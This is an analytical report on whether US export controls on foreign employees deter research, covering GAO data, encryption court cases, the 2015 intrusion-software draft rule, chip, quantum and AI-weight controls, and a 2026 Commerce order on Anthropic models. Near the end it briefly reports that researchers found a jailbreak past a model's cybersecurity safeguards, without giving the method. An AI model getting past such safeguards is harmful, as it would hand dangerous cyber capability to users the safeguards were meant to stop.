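Each explanation is probably right about a different kind of company. A chip maker that files dozens of applications a year knows what BIS will accept and can give new employees other work while they wait. A company with its first foreign scientist has neither advantage. Companies of this second kind that gave up would not appear in the committee's figures, so the figures can't show how many there were.

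Past approvals also offer limited reassurance, because policy can change. BIS reports granting more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List during the Biden administration, but only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. Those licenses were not for employees, but a company planning a multi-year research project has to consider whether BIS will still renew a key engineer's license halfway through.

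### Visas and licenses compared

In 2011, GAO compared deemed-export licenses with visas. From fiscal 2004 to 2009, the government approved about 1.05 million H-1B specialty-occupation visas for nationals of 13 "countries of concern" to work in engineering, computing, and the physical and life sciences. Over the same period, Commerce approved deemed-export licenses covering 3,178 nationals of those countries, or about three people for every thousand visas.

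GAO concluded that employers might be getting licenses for too few people, though it acknowledged that not every visa holder needs one. Commerce objected that the share of foreign employees with licenses was about right, because about 0.3% of ordinary exports also needed a license. GAO replied that Commerce had given no reason why the two proportions should match, and it's hard to see one.

A breakdown by country makes the gap look smaller. Nationals of one country received about 818,000 of the visas, but licenses covered only 444 of those nationals. GAO did not name the country, but it is almost certainly India, whose citizens could receive some controlled technology under an exception that required no license. Without that country, the ratio rises to about 12 licensed people for every thousand visas. The visa totals probably also count many people more than once. They reached 204,000 in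 one year, but Congress had capped most new visas of this kind at about 85,000 a year, so the totals must include many renewals and changes of employer.

The remaining gap suggests that many employers did not apply when they should have. But it is weak evidence of chilling, because every visa in the comparison was for someone an employer wanted to hire. Some of these people did work that needed no license. Others saw controlled technology illegally, perhaps because their employers had never heard of the rule. A third group may have been kept away from controlled work that BIS would have licensed. Only the third group would count as chilled, and GAO's comparison doesn't show how large it was. The comparison also omits anyone who went unsponsored because of the rule.

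GAO's interviews suggest that much of the gap arose because companies did not know about the licenses. Officials and most of the 33 companies, universities and other organizations GAO met said this was true of many small and medium-sized companies, especially in fast-growing fields such as biotechnology. The FBI counted nearly 500 biotechnology companies in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. Commerce planned to approach about 300 companies and universities in 2007 but reached only about 11% of them.

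Starting in February 2011, employers had to state on a revised visa form whether the foreign worker would need an export license, which made it harder to remain unaware of the rules. For *Export's human touch*, Gillis interviewed compliance staff at two technology companies about the form. Dennis Farrell of Analog Devices called it "a godsend" because it made the personnel department take part in export compliance. Jonathan Wise of Agilent didn't find it particularly onerous, since companies already had to answer the question. A BIS official told Gillis that many immigration and personnel staff had not previously known about their export obligations.

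Experienced compliance managers were the least likely to mind the form. If the rule deterred employers who understood it, sponsorship of foreign workers should have fallen after 2011 in controlled fields compared with similar uncontrolled ones. Gillis's interviews are too few and too close to the change to show whether that happened.

### The 2004 trial and later fines

The only deemed-export case to reach trial by 2006 dates from 2004 and involved an American company whose main shareholder was a Chinese firm controlled by China's government. The company had trained three Chinese employees in controlled manufacturing technology without getting licenses, and knowledge with direct military uses reached China as a result. Few American research laboratories would find their own hiring similar, so the case gives them little reason to fear severe punishment for ordinary hiring mistakes.

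Civil fines were more common but still rare. GAO found that from fiscal 2004 to 2009, Commerce fined 14 companies, or two to three a year, a total of about $2.3 million for giving foreign nationals unauthorized access to technology. The fines averaged about $164,000 per company, and the largest was $560,000. In criminal cases, one company and two individuals lost their export privileges for 20 years. For a company that earns most of its revenue abroad, losing the right to export would be a much greater threat than a fine, and might justify caution even if the odds of losing it are low.

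BIS has since become much more aggressive, reporting $108 million in civil penalties for 2025, up from $10 million in 2024. But the landmark cases it highlighted concerned chip-making equipment, design software and servers that companies allegedly sold or diverted to China, and none was about what an employee saw in an American laboratory.

### Employers that rejected people who needed no license

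The best direct evidence of overcaution comes from discrimination law. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to reject citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. The deemed-export rule exempts these groups and uses the act's definition of a protected individual. An employer that turns them away to comply with export controls has therefore misread the rules and may have broken discrimination law.

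The Justice Department has reached settlements with several employers over this kind of mistake:

- In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay $132,000. It had limited a document-review project to US citizens because the documents fell under the arms rules.
- In 2019 Honda Aircraft agreed to pay $44,626 over at least 25 job advertisements that required US citizenship or, in some cases, permanent residence.
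- In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000. Its export-compliance checks had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work.

The Honda and Clifford Chance cases fit the narrow definition of chilling unusually well. The work was lawful, no license was necessary, and the employers excluded people because of what they thought the export rules required. Both employers could get good legal advice, so smaller employers have presumably made the same mistake. The General Motors case is closer to an unnecessary burden, since the company would employ permanent residents who produced the passport.

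Careful employers can find it hard to satisfy both laws. Paul DiVecchio, an export consultant whom Gillis interviewed, advised companies to ask job applicants about their citizenship on a questionnaire and to explain that they would use the answer only for export compliance. This identifies licensing problems early, but it also puts a candidate's nationality in the file before the company decides whether to hire them.

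These settlements are few, and none identifies a research project that an employer gave up. They also leave out the people the deemed-export rule affects most. The act's ban on citizenship-status discrimination does not protect most workers on temporary visas, so a company can usually reject all of them rather than apply for licenses. Such a company would appear in neither BIS's refusals nor the Justice Department's settlements.

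## Encryption code and the 2015 draft rule on intrusion software

The research exclusion normally exempts work that scientists intend to publish from export controls. In the 1990s the government did not apply it to encryption software, and two professors who wanted to publish encryption programs went to court. In 2015, computer-security researchers objected to a draft rule on hacking tools because they thought it would cover their everyday conversations. The government loosened its rules both times, so these disputes also give some evidence on whether complaints fade once a rule is narrowed.

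### Bernstein's encryption program

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish it as a scientific paper, as source code and as instructions in English. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) recounts that he asked the State Department whether he needed a license. The department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license for all three. In June 1995, after he sued, the department explained that its rules did not restrict the paper.

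Bernstein had by then spent about three years arguing with the government, according to McCullagh (2003). If he held the paper back because of the department's first answer, that fits the narrow definition of chilling, since the paper never needed a license. The government made the mistake, and a more careful applicant could not have avoided it.

In December 1996 President Clinton moved export controls on civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. The EAR's exceptions for published software, fundamental research and teaching did not apply to encryption software. Putting encryption code on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export. Exporting the same code in a printed book required no license, but exporting it on a floppy disk did.

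### The First Amendment argument

American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", which means making people get official permission before they speak. One reason is that a licensing system can lead people to censor themselves even if officials never refuse anyone. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Its reasoning had three main steps:

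- Source code is a form of expression. Programmers write it for each other to read, and cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations.
- Officials had almost unlimited discretion. They could refuse a license whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy.
- Applicants had too little protection. The 90-day deadline no longer applied once a case went to the President, and no court could review a refusal.

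The government argued that code is different from other writing because it can make a computer do something. The majority replied that a text does not lose its protection because it has a function. Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought most people want encryption code to use rather than to read, so exporting it is more like shipping a device than publishing an article. He accepted that Bernstein's own academic use was expressive and might deserve protection, but he would not have struck down the whole scheme because of it.

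The majority also kept its ruling narrow. It took no position on compiled object code and said that much software is not expressive. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, which might have justified a restraint.

The ruling never took effect. The Departments of Commerce and Justice announced that the encryption rules remained "in full effect" while they considered an appeal. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion.

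That rehearing never happened. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let people post publicly available encryption code if they notified the government, and the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised that officials did not want researchers to email them about every change to an algorithm. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) reported that the judge had relied on such promises and dismissed the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

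Accounts differ on why Bernstein's case ended, but neither reason given settles the constitutional question. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* dates the decision to July 2003 and says Bernstein lacked standing (a sufficient stake to sue). According to a timeline on Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, the dispute was not yet ripe for a decision.

### Junger's website and class

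Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were controlled. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but he would need a license for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. He never applied for a license, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000).

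The ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* notes that Junger also worried he might not be allowed to admit foreign students to the class. His fear was reasonable, because the exception for teaching did not cover encryption software and showing source code to a foreign student could be a deemed export.

In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed the trial court and held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the license requirement. It noted that national security can outweigh the right to speak, and that the government must then show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider under the January 2000 rules.

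The law is unsettled. The Sixth Circuit's decision supports the claim that source code is speech, but it leaves open when the government may require a license to publish it. The opinion that answered that question has no force as precedent. Both professors wanted to publish their code. A company that keeps its code secret would have a harder time arguing that a license requirement is censorship, although telling a colleague something is also speech.

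The Bernstein panel thought the rules had chilled scientists, and it had some grounds for this in the record. Junger stated that he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules. Another man had learned that he had violated them by posting a program online, and someone who had written a third program had faced a criminal investigation. Bernstein's side collected these statements for a lawsuit, and they don't show how many cryptographers held work back. Most of the work did need a license under the rules as written, so its loss was largely the intended effect of a very broad control.

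### What the 2013 entry covered

The next dispute began in December 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software," meaning software designed to get past a computer's defenses and then take or change data or make the machine follow outside instructions. The Arrangement is a group of countries, then 41 including the United States, that agree on common export-control lists. Each member then writes the lists into its own law. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (2016) that the controls were meant to catch products from Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma in Germany and Vupen in France. Repressive governments had reportedly used products of this kind to spy on dissidents.

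The members controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left the software itself off the list because otherwise anyone who forwarded an infected email abroad might have become an illegal exporter without knowing it.

The technology entry caused most of the problems. To fix a security flaw, an engineer often has to know how someone could exploit it, and that knowledge also helps in developing intrusion software. Wolf said that while drafting the US version, his department became concerned that the entry could harm the country's own cyber defenses. It then took what he called the unprecedented step of asking for comments before adopting a Wassenaar control.

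The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, a draft rule published in May 2015, proposed requiring a license for every country except Canada and removing nearly all the usual exceptions. Under the draft, controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers." Licenses would presumptively be refused for products with "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws that have no fix yet.

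### Why a bug report might need a license

Published research was exempt, but security researchers often keep a new flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it, so that criminals can't use it first. This responsible practice could therefore bring their work under the controls. BIS said that information about a vulnerability and its causes would not be controlled. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, thought that it sometimes would be. They said the rule could cover emails, bug-tracking systems, instant messages and even some face-to-face conversations.

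Goodwin (2016), in *Written Testimony of Cristin Flynn Goodwin*, gave Congress an example from Microsoft, where she was a lawyer:

1. A researcher in Switzerland sends Microsoft a report of a flaw, along with code that demonstrates it.
2. An American employee wants to discuss the details with the researcher but would probably need a license to reply.
3. The employee turns to a colleague instead, a Polish citizen who works in Britain. That conversation may need a license too.
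4. The company spends 6 to 10 hours preparing an application and waits about 30 days for approval.
5. The two colleagues confirm the flaw and sketch a fix. They may then need more licenses to show it to the developers, depending on the developers' nationalities.

Microsoft handled more than 1,000 reports like this a year. If each had required an application, the paperwork would have taken 6,000 to 10,000 hours, as much work as three to five people do full time in a year. Microsoft could easily have afforded that. The month's wait was a more serious problem, because it would have left customers exposed to a flaw the company already knew about.

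BIS expected to issue broad licenses, which would have reduced the number of applications. But a company can't easily get a license in advance for a conversation it doesn't foresee. Commenters told Commerce that many people who find flaws are self-taught, and that companies have often never heard of them before they report one. McGuire (2016), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, added that Symantec, the security company she represented, would not know what to write in an application because its tests find flaws nobody expected.

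McGuire overstated the draft's reach when she testified that Symantec's American staff would need a license for any detailed discussion of a new flaw with a colleague in the United States who was not a US citizen. The deemed-export rule exempts permanent residents and refugees.

### The companies' estimates

Three companies estimated how many licenses they would need:

- Symantec expected to need about 1,000 at first and possibly many more. It normally filed fewer than a dozen applications a year.
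- Microsoft expected to need "hundreds or thousands."
- Google expected to need thousands and perhaps tens of thousands.

For comparison, BIS processed about 30,500 applications of all kinds in 2025. The companies' figures are rough, and at least some seem to be based on a separate license for each exchange, which broad licenses would have made unnecessary. The companies also wanted to defeat the draft. But even if Symantec overestimated tenfold, its filings would still have risen at least about eightfold.

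The complaint came from companies with an interest in the outcome, but also from Privacy International, which campaigns against the spyware trade. Its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* found that the draft lacked clear protection for security research. This criticism and Commerce's own doubts make the concern about the draft's scope more credible than the universities' 2005 predictions about laboratory equipment. They do not show that anyone in the United States abandoned research, since the draft never took effect.

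### HP's withdrawal from a contest in Japan

Japan had already put the 2013 controls into force, and the American company Hewlett-Packard did pull out of Pwn2Own there. In the contest, researchers demonstrate flaws in popular products. Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative bought each flaw and immediately passed the details to the product's maker. Before the 2015 contest, it had warned entrants to ask their lawyers whether they needed export authorization, according to Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*.

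HP sponsored the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Vancouver that spring but withdrew from the mobile-phone edition in Tokyo in November. It cited the complexity of getting import and export licenses in real time, according to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12): PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar*, the contest's organizer, Ruiu (2015), called it the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording. HP reportedly spent more than $1 million on legal advice. Jewel Timpe, who managed HP's threat research, would not confirm that figure to Threatpost, though Ruiu insisted it was no joke.

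The company held its contest in Vancouver but not the similar one in Japan, although both countries belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Timpe and Ruiu both said Canada's version of the rules was much clearer than Japan's, which suggests that unclear rules mattered at least as much as the control itself.

Whether HP needed a license in Japan is less certain. McGuire testified that Japan had made exceptions for nearly every kind of security product and research. If she was right, HP may have given up lawful work because it could not be sure the work was lawful, which is chilling in the narrow sense. If HP did need licenses, it was blocked because no government could issue them during a live contest.

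The loss was also smaller than some people suggested. Goodwin told Congress that a conference had been cancelled, but Ruiu had announced that the contest would go on and was looking for other sponsors. HP's withdrawal removed a major buyer of flaws, but researchers could still report their findings through other channels.

Meanwhile, the controls did little to stop Hacking Team, one of their intended targets. According to McGuire, Italy gave the company a blanket license to export around the world. Vupen, another target, had repeatedly entered teams in the Pwn2Own hacking contest. It would have been hard for a rule based on what the technology could do to separate Vupen's spyware business from its contest entries.

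### The renegotiation and the later US rule

Commerce received more than 260 comments by Wolf's count, virtually all negative. In December 2015, 125 members of Congress raised concerns in a letter to the President's National Security Advisor, according to the hearing record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Wassenaar* (2017). Wolf told Congress in January 2016 that the department would not adopt the draft as written. On February 29 the Obama administration decided to renegotiate the control itself, according to Langevin's (2016) House statement, *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*.

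McGuire had argued that exceptions could not solve the problem because attackers and defenders use the same tools. Only intent separates them, she reasoned, and a technical list can't describe intent. The Wassenaar members partly avoided this problem in December 2017 by describing activities instead of tools. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) reports that the new text exempted the sharing of information to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to security incidents. Google had asked for much the same thing in 2015, proposing that nobody should ever need a license to report a bug to the people who could fix it.

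BIS did not publish a US rule until October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule created a license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send controlled tools and technology to most countries without applying for a license. The exception also covers most sharing with foreign employees in the United States. It does not cover embargoed countries such as Iran, many dealings with the governments of countries such as China and Russia, or exports that the sender has reason to know someone will use to break into systems without permission.

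The reaction was much milder than in 2015, and the remaining complaints were narrower. Virus Bulletin had already welcomed the 2017 text. Microsoft objected that the US rule might require it to check whether an outside researcher was working for a restricted government, which could slow cooperation. BIS kept the restriction on those governments. In space science, by contrast, universities made much the same complaints after the 2014 reform as before it. One likely reason is that the security exemptions named the activities people were worried about, while the satellite reform left rockets and many other university projects under the arms rules.

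The Tokyo contest recovered before the Wassenaar members agreed on the new wording in December 2017. Gorenc (2017), in *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo*, announced an edition for November 1 and 2 with more than $500,000 in prizes. Childs (2017), in *Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017*, expected it to be the largest mobile edition so far. By then, Trend Micro, a security company based in Tokyo, had bought the Zero Day Initiative from HP, and a Japanese owner may have found Japan's rules easier to work with.

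## Exemptions for employees in chip, quantum and AI model controls, 2018–2026

The 2021 exception for cybersecurity tools let companies share them with their own foreign employees without a license in most cases. When BIS began to control advanced chips, quantum computers and AI models, it went further and exempted many foreign employees from the start, because it accepted that requiring licenses for them could damage American research.

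These exemptions are stronger evidence than complaints from companies, because officials chose not to use a licensing system they ran. But the officials acted on a prediction and did not measure how much research the licenses would have stopped.

### The 2018 consultation

In November 2018 the Trump administration asked the public which "emerging technologies" it should control. The candidates included AI, quantum computing, genetic engineering and molecular robots. The Commerce Department called the exercise "largely informational", according to Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research*.

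The main worry was about research that universities did with companies, because the fundamental research exclusion already protected most of what they did alone. Steve Eisner, Stanford's director of export compliance, told Axios that Stanford, Harvard, MIT and other leading universities did not accept export-controlled work as a matter of policy. If the government controlled AI, these universities might have to give up AI projects with companies and their funding. Eisner thought that accepting controlled work instead could deter the best foreign students from applying. Christian Troncoso of BSA, a software trade association, said companies were just as concerned about losing a vital source of research.

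In January 2020, BIS restricted only one kind of AI program, which people use to train neural networks to recognize objects in satellite images and similar data. It put the program in a holding category for technologies not yet listed elsewhere on the control list. Under the regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Regional stability*, a listing in this category expires after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a regular entry. The restriction created no new license requirements for laboratories working on language models or robots.

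The 2018 warnings therefore went untested, like the universities' predictions about laboratory equipment in 2005. The warnings may have helped keep the control narrow, but there is no direct evidence of that. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* reports that BIS officials said the 2018 comments informed their later policy work on advanced chips.

### The October 2022 chip rule

On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips, the machines that make them, and related software and technology. It reviewed license applications with a "presumption of denial", which means that it refused them unless the applicant could show a good reason for approval. (BIS relaxed this policy for certain chips in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).)

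BIS excluded deemed exports from the new requirement. Under the usual deemed-export rule, a chip company in California would have needed a license to show the newly controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in its own office. With the exclusion, the company could share the technology with the engineer, but neither could send it to China without a license. The exclusion applied only to the new requirement, so the company might still need a deemed-export license for technology that BIS controlled for another reason. The exclusion was still in the regulations in June 2026.

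Because of the presumption of denial, this exclusion mattered much more than one would expect from the old refusal rates. In the 2000s, BIS expected to approve most deemed-export applications and rejected fewer than 1% of them. If it had treated a release to a Chinese engineer as an export to China under the 2022 policy, it might have refused most applications. Some companies would then have had to take experienced engineers off their existing projects.

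BIS gave several reasons for the exclusion, which the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) and a later audit recorded:

- Licensing employees could impair American companies' innovation and technological leadership.
- The national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese employees would illegally transfer technology.
- Companies already had an incentive to guard their secrets, since a leak could threaten their survival and lead to prosecution.
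- The State Department had screened visa holders for links to illicit technology transfer, and sending the technology to China remained illegal without a license. A deemed-export license would not stop someone who was willing to break that law.

The 2018 export-control statute supports the first two reasons. It states that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science and technology, and directs officials to consider how controls affect that lead. Lost research therefore counted as a harm to security, and officials did not have to weigh it against security as a business interest. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy cleared the exclusion after discussions with the National Security Council, so it was not simply a concession by the Commerce Department.

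### The inspector general's objection

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General warned in October 2023 that the exclusion could let controlled technology reach China's military. BIS relied partly on companies to track what their foreign employees could see, but it had no program to check whether their safeguards worked. It had also given up the information about each employee that a license application would have provided. The office asked BIS to consider a plan to reduce the risk.

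BIS asked the public about the exclusion later that month. Most comments supported it. Commenters predicted that licensing would interfere with recruiting, force companies to remove experienced staff and disrupt project planning. BIS kept the exclusion and cited these comments as one reason for not writing a plan to reduce the risk.

The office replied in an audit, *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats from China’s Military-Civilian* (2024), that BIS had asked for comments on whether to license employees, but not on how to reduce the risk without licensing them. BIS accepted the office's recommendation in August 2024 and planned more outreach to companies. The office wanted an action plan with measurable steps, and warned that companies might neglect their safeguards if nobody assessed them.

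The office objected only to the lack of anything to replace the licenses, and expressly did not dispute the decision to exempt employees. Neither of its reports identified a case in which an exempt employee had passed technology to China, though both are easy to cite as evidence that the exemption was a mistake.

In the same audit, the inspector general's office examined a sample of 76 approved licenses for exports to China and found that BIS had followed its rules in every case. Because BIS stopped requiring applications for exempt employees, they have no license files to audit, so neither BIS nor the inspector general could show whether the exemption was safe or dangerous.

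BIS's point about incentives is reasonable but incomplete. A chip company will try hard to protect a design that a competitor could use. It has less reason to protect an older process that no longer earns much money, even if a Chinese military supplier would find it valuable. Inspections would have addressed this gap at some cost to the companies, while letting foreign engineers keep working. BIS could therefore have answered most of the objection without bringing back the problem that the exclusion was meant to solve.

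### Limits on Americans' "support"

The October 2022 rule also required Americans to get a license for certain activities that support the production of advanced chips in China. The exclusion for employees did not remove this requirement, because the exclusion applies to the deemed-export rule, which restricts what foreigners learn in the United States.

According to GAO, BIS reasoned that Chinese policy deliberately mixes civilian and military work, so an American may be unable to tell which they are helping. The rule therefore requires a license even if the American cannot determine how the Chinese side will use the items, which removes one kind of uncertainty by making the control broader.

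This requirement is most likely to affect university chip research that involves partners in China. An engineering professor might, for example, advise a Chinese manufacturer or run a joint project with an institute that supplies one. The research exclusion may not settle whether the professor needs a license, because it exempts information, not the activities that the requirement covers. American space scientists had a similar problem with "defense services" under the arms rules.

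There is little evidence of how often the controls have led academics to abandon projects. For its December 2024 review of the chip rules, GAO analyzed 145 public comments and interviewed four companies, a lawyer and two industry associations. It did not interview universities, and it mentioned no abandoned academic projects in its summary of the complaints.

Some of the companies said they had stopped exporting until they could work out what the rules meant, and some said they had dropped customers they thought might concern BIS. One complaint was that two engineers could read the same provision completely differently. Where the exports were lawful, this was a chilling effect on trade, and a university with fewer lawyers could well react the same way.

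GAO sorted the complaints into ten categories, including cost, complexity and lost business, none of which was about hiring or keeping foreign staff. One would expect this if the exclusion had solved the problem for employees, though GAO did not ask what would have happened without it.

### Quantum and advanced chips in 2024

In September 2024 BIS added controls on quantum computers, several chip technologies and machines that print metal parts. This time it divided employees by nationality, by technology and by when their employer had hired them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024) explains the arrangement. For the technologies in the table below, the new controls required no deemed-export license for employees from most countries. They treated citizens of China, Russia and other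 countries on two BIS lists of concern differently:

| Technology | Already employed on September 6, 2024 | Hired later |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | Exempt | Exempt, but the employer must report |
| Gate-all-around transistors, used in the most advanced chips | Exempt, but the employer must report | License required |
| Metal 3D printing | Exempt | License required |
| Certain machines for etching chips | Exempt | Exempt |

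The exemptions that required reports were "general licenses", standing permissions that an employer can use without applying. The exemptions for existing staff also covered future versions of the technology, so an engineer would not lose access when a project advanced. None of the exemptions covered people on BIS's lists of restricted parties.

For quantum computing, employers had to send BIS a report within 60 days of the rule's publication and then every year, with the information BIS normally expects in a deemed-export application. They also had to tell BIS within 30 days if a covered employee left or lost their job. If BIS thought someone's access was a security problem, it could start requiring a license for that person.

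BIS made an unusually strong case for the quantum exemption. It noted that temporary residents earn more than half of American degrees in quantum fields, that experts are scarce worldwide, and that major discoveries come from many countries. It said requiring licenses for employees from the countries of concern would be "devastating" to progress. It also acknowledged that uncertainty about immigration policy was making jobs abroad more attractive, so some of these people might leave even with the exemption.

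But BIS did not yet have the figures to support its prediction. In the same rule, it asked companies how many people would need licenses if it withdrew the exemption, and whether they would move research elsewhere. It also asked whether licensing would affect research meant for publication, proprietary research or both. It planned to use the answers to decide whether to require licenses later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it had required licenses for metal 3D printing because it lacked "comparable information" about that field. To get a broader exemption, a field therefore needed evidence that it depended on foreign staff. This gave companies a reason to document that dependence and to exaggerate it.

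BIS compromised on advanced transistors. A Chinese engineer who already worked on them could continue, but one who graduated the following spring would need a license, and BIS set a presumption of denial for exports to the countries of concern. A company with other candidates would have good reason to hire one of them instead. BIS largely intended this effect, even though it also worried about companies' ability to recruit experts.

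### The control on AI model weights

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It expanded the chip controls and created the first export control on model weights, the numbers learned in training that let whoever holds them run a model. The rule explains that BIS focused on weights because a model's basic design is often public or fairly easy to work out, while producing new weights for an advanced model requires huge numbers of chips. BIS feared that the most capable models would help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

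The new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations. A company needed a license to export them to any country. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* reports that BIS would presume approval of license applications for a group of close partner countries and companies based there, and presume denial elsewhere.

The control did not cover model weights that a developer had published, however powerful the model. BIS also exempted any unpublished model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. As published models improved, companies could have exported more of their unpublished ones without a license. When BIS issued the control, it believed that no existing model met the criteria, according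 to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

The rule exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of any nationality at companies based in the United States or one of the partner countries. An American AI company could therefore give a long-term Chinese employee access to its most advanced weights without a license or a report under this control.

Whether the weight control exempted someone depended on the kind of job they held. In the 2024 rule, BIS had made clear that its exemption for existing staff also covered people who were not permanent and regular employees, such as new hires. The weight control did not include that extension. A summer intern or visiting academic might therefore have needed a license to handle the weights, and BIS would normally have refused one for a Chinese citizen. An AI company could have let such people use the model without giving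 them the weights, but that would not have worked for research on the model's internal workings.

The control also left out much of a company's secret research. It did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code, according to Mondaq, and it did not cover training methods. Two researchers could discuss an unpublished training method without this control applying, though other controls might.

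Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. The compliance deadline was May 15, 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance Regarding Advanced*. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. During that time, in June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order restricting two named Anthropic models.

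Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule removed the control on model weights on November 19, 2026. The replacement focuses on chips, including Chinese companies' remote use of them through data centers in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) reports that it also lets BIS tell individual companies that they need a license for specified chip exports.

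The weight control therefore provides no evidence about whether such a rule would drive researchers away. A cautious company might have restricted temporary staff while the text was in the regulations, but there is no record of one that did. The control is more useful as an example of what regulators thought was workable. Even when they believed a model could help someone build a biological weapon, they chose not to require licenses for the developer's permanent foreign staff.

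### Licensing, exempting and reporting

BIS used three designs for employees in these controls:

| Design | Before the employee gets access | What BIS learns |
|---|---|---|
| License each person | The employer applies and waits for approval | The person's background, before access |
| Exempt | No application or report | Nothing, unless someone reports a violation |
| Exempt and report | No application | The person's background, possibly months after access began |

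Reporting removes the delay, the part of licensing that most harms a start-up or a short internship, but not much of the paperwork. A quantum company that hires its first Chinese physicist must collect roughly the same information as for a license application, and then report every year. A large company can easily handle that, but a small one might still prefer a candidate who requires no report.

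The company still can't be sure that a particular physicist will be able to finish a long project, because BIS can require a license for that physicist at any time. The physicist may dislike working for an employer that sends personal details to the government. The annual reports could show how many people joined and left, but not how many decided not to apply.

Reporting answers only part of the inspector general's objection, because BIS can learn from reports who has access but not whether the company's safeguards work. The government could combine reports with inspections and still let employees start work immediately.

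The delay in reporting also matters more for model weights than for chipmaking knowledge. An engineer usually takes years to learn how to make an advanced chip, so an annual report may reach BIS while the agency can still limit what the engineer learns. Someone with access to a model's weights may be able to copy all of them long before the next report is due. The AI Diffusion Rule called for strict security where companies stored advanced weights abroad, but its exemption for permanent employees did not depend on how well the company protected the weights at home.

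## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to get a license before any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, could use its two newest models. This was the first export control on access to an AI model that the government enforced. The earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which never took effect in practice, would have exempted a developer's permanent employees. The June order lasted only 18 days, but no earlier case comes as close to a control on what AI researchers may do with their company's own models.

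### What the letters required

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a "jailbreak", a way past some of those safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

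At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell one company that a named activity now needs a license. Commerce had regularly used them to restrict chip sales to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic needed a license before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to a copy Bloomberg obtained, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

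American users needed no license, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Anthropic confirmed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered its own foreign employees.

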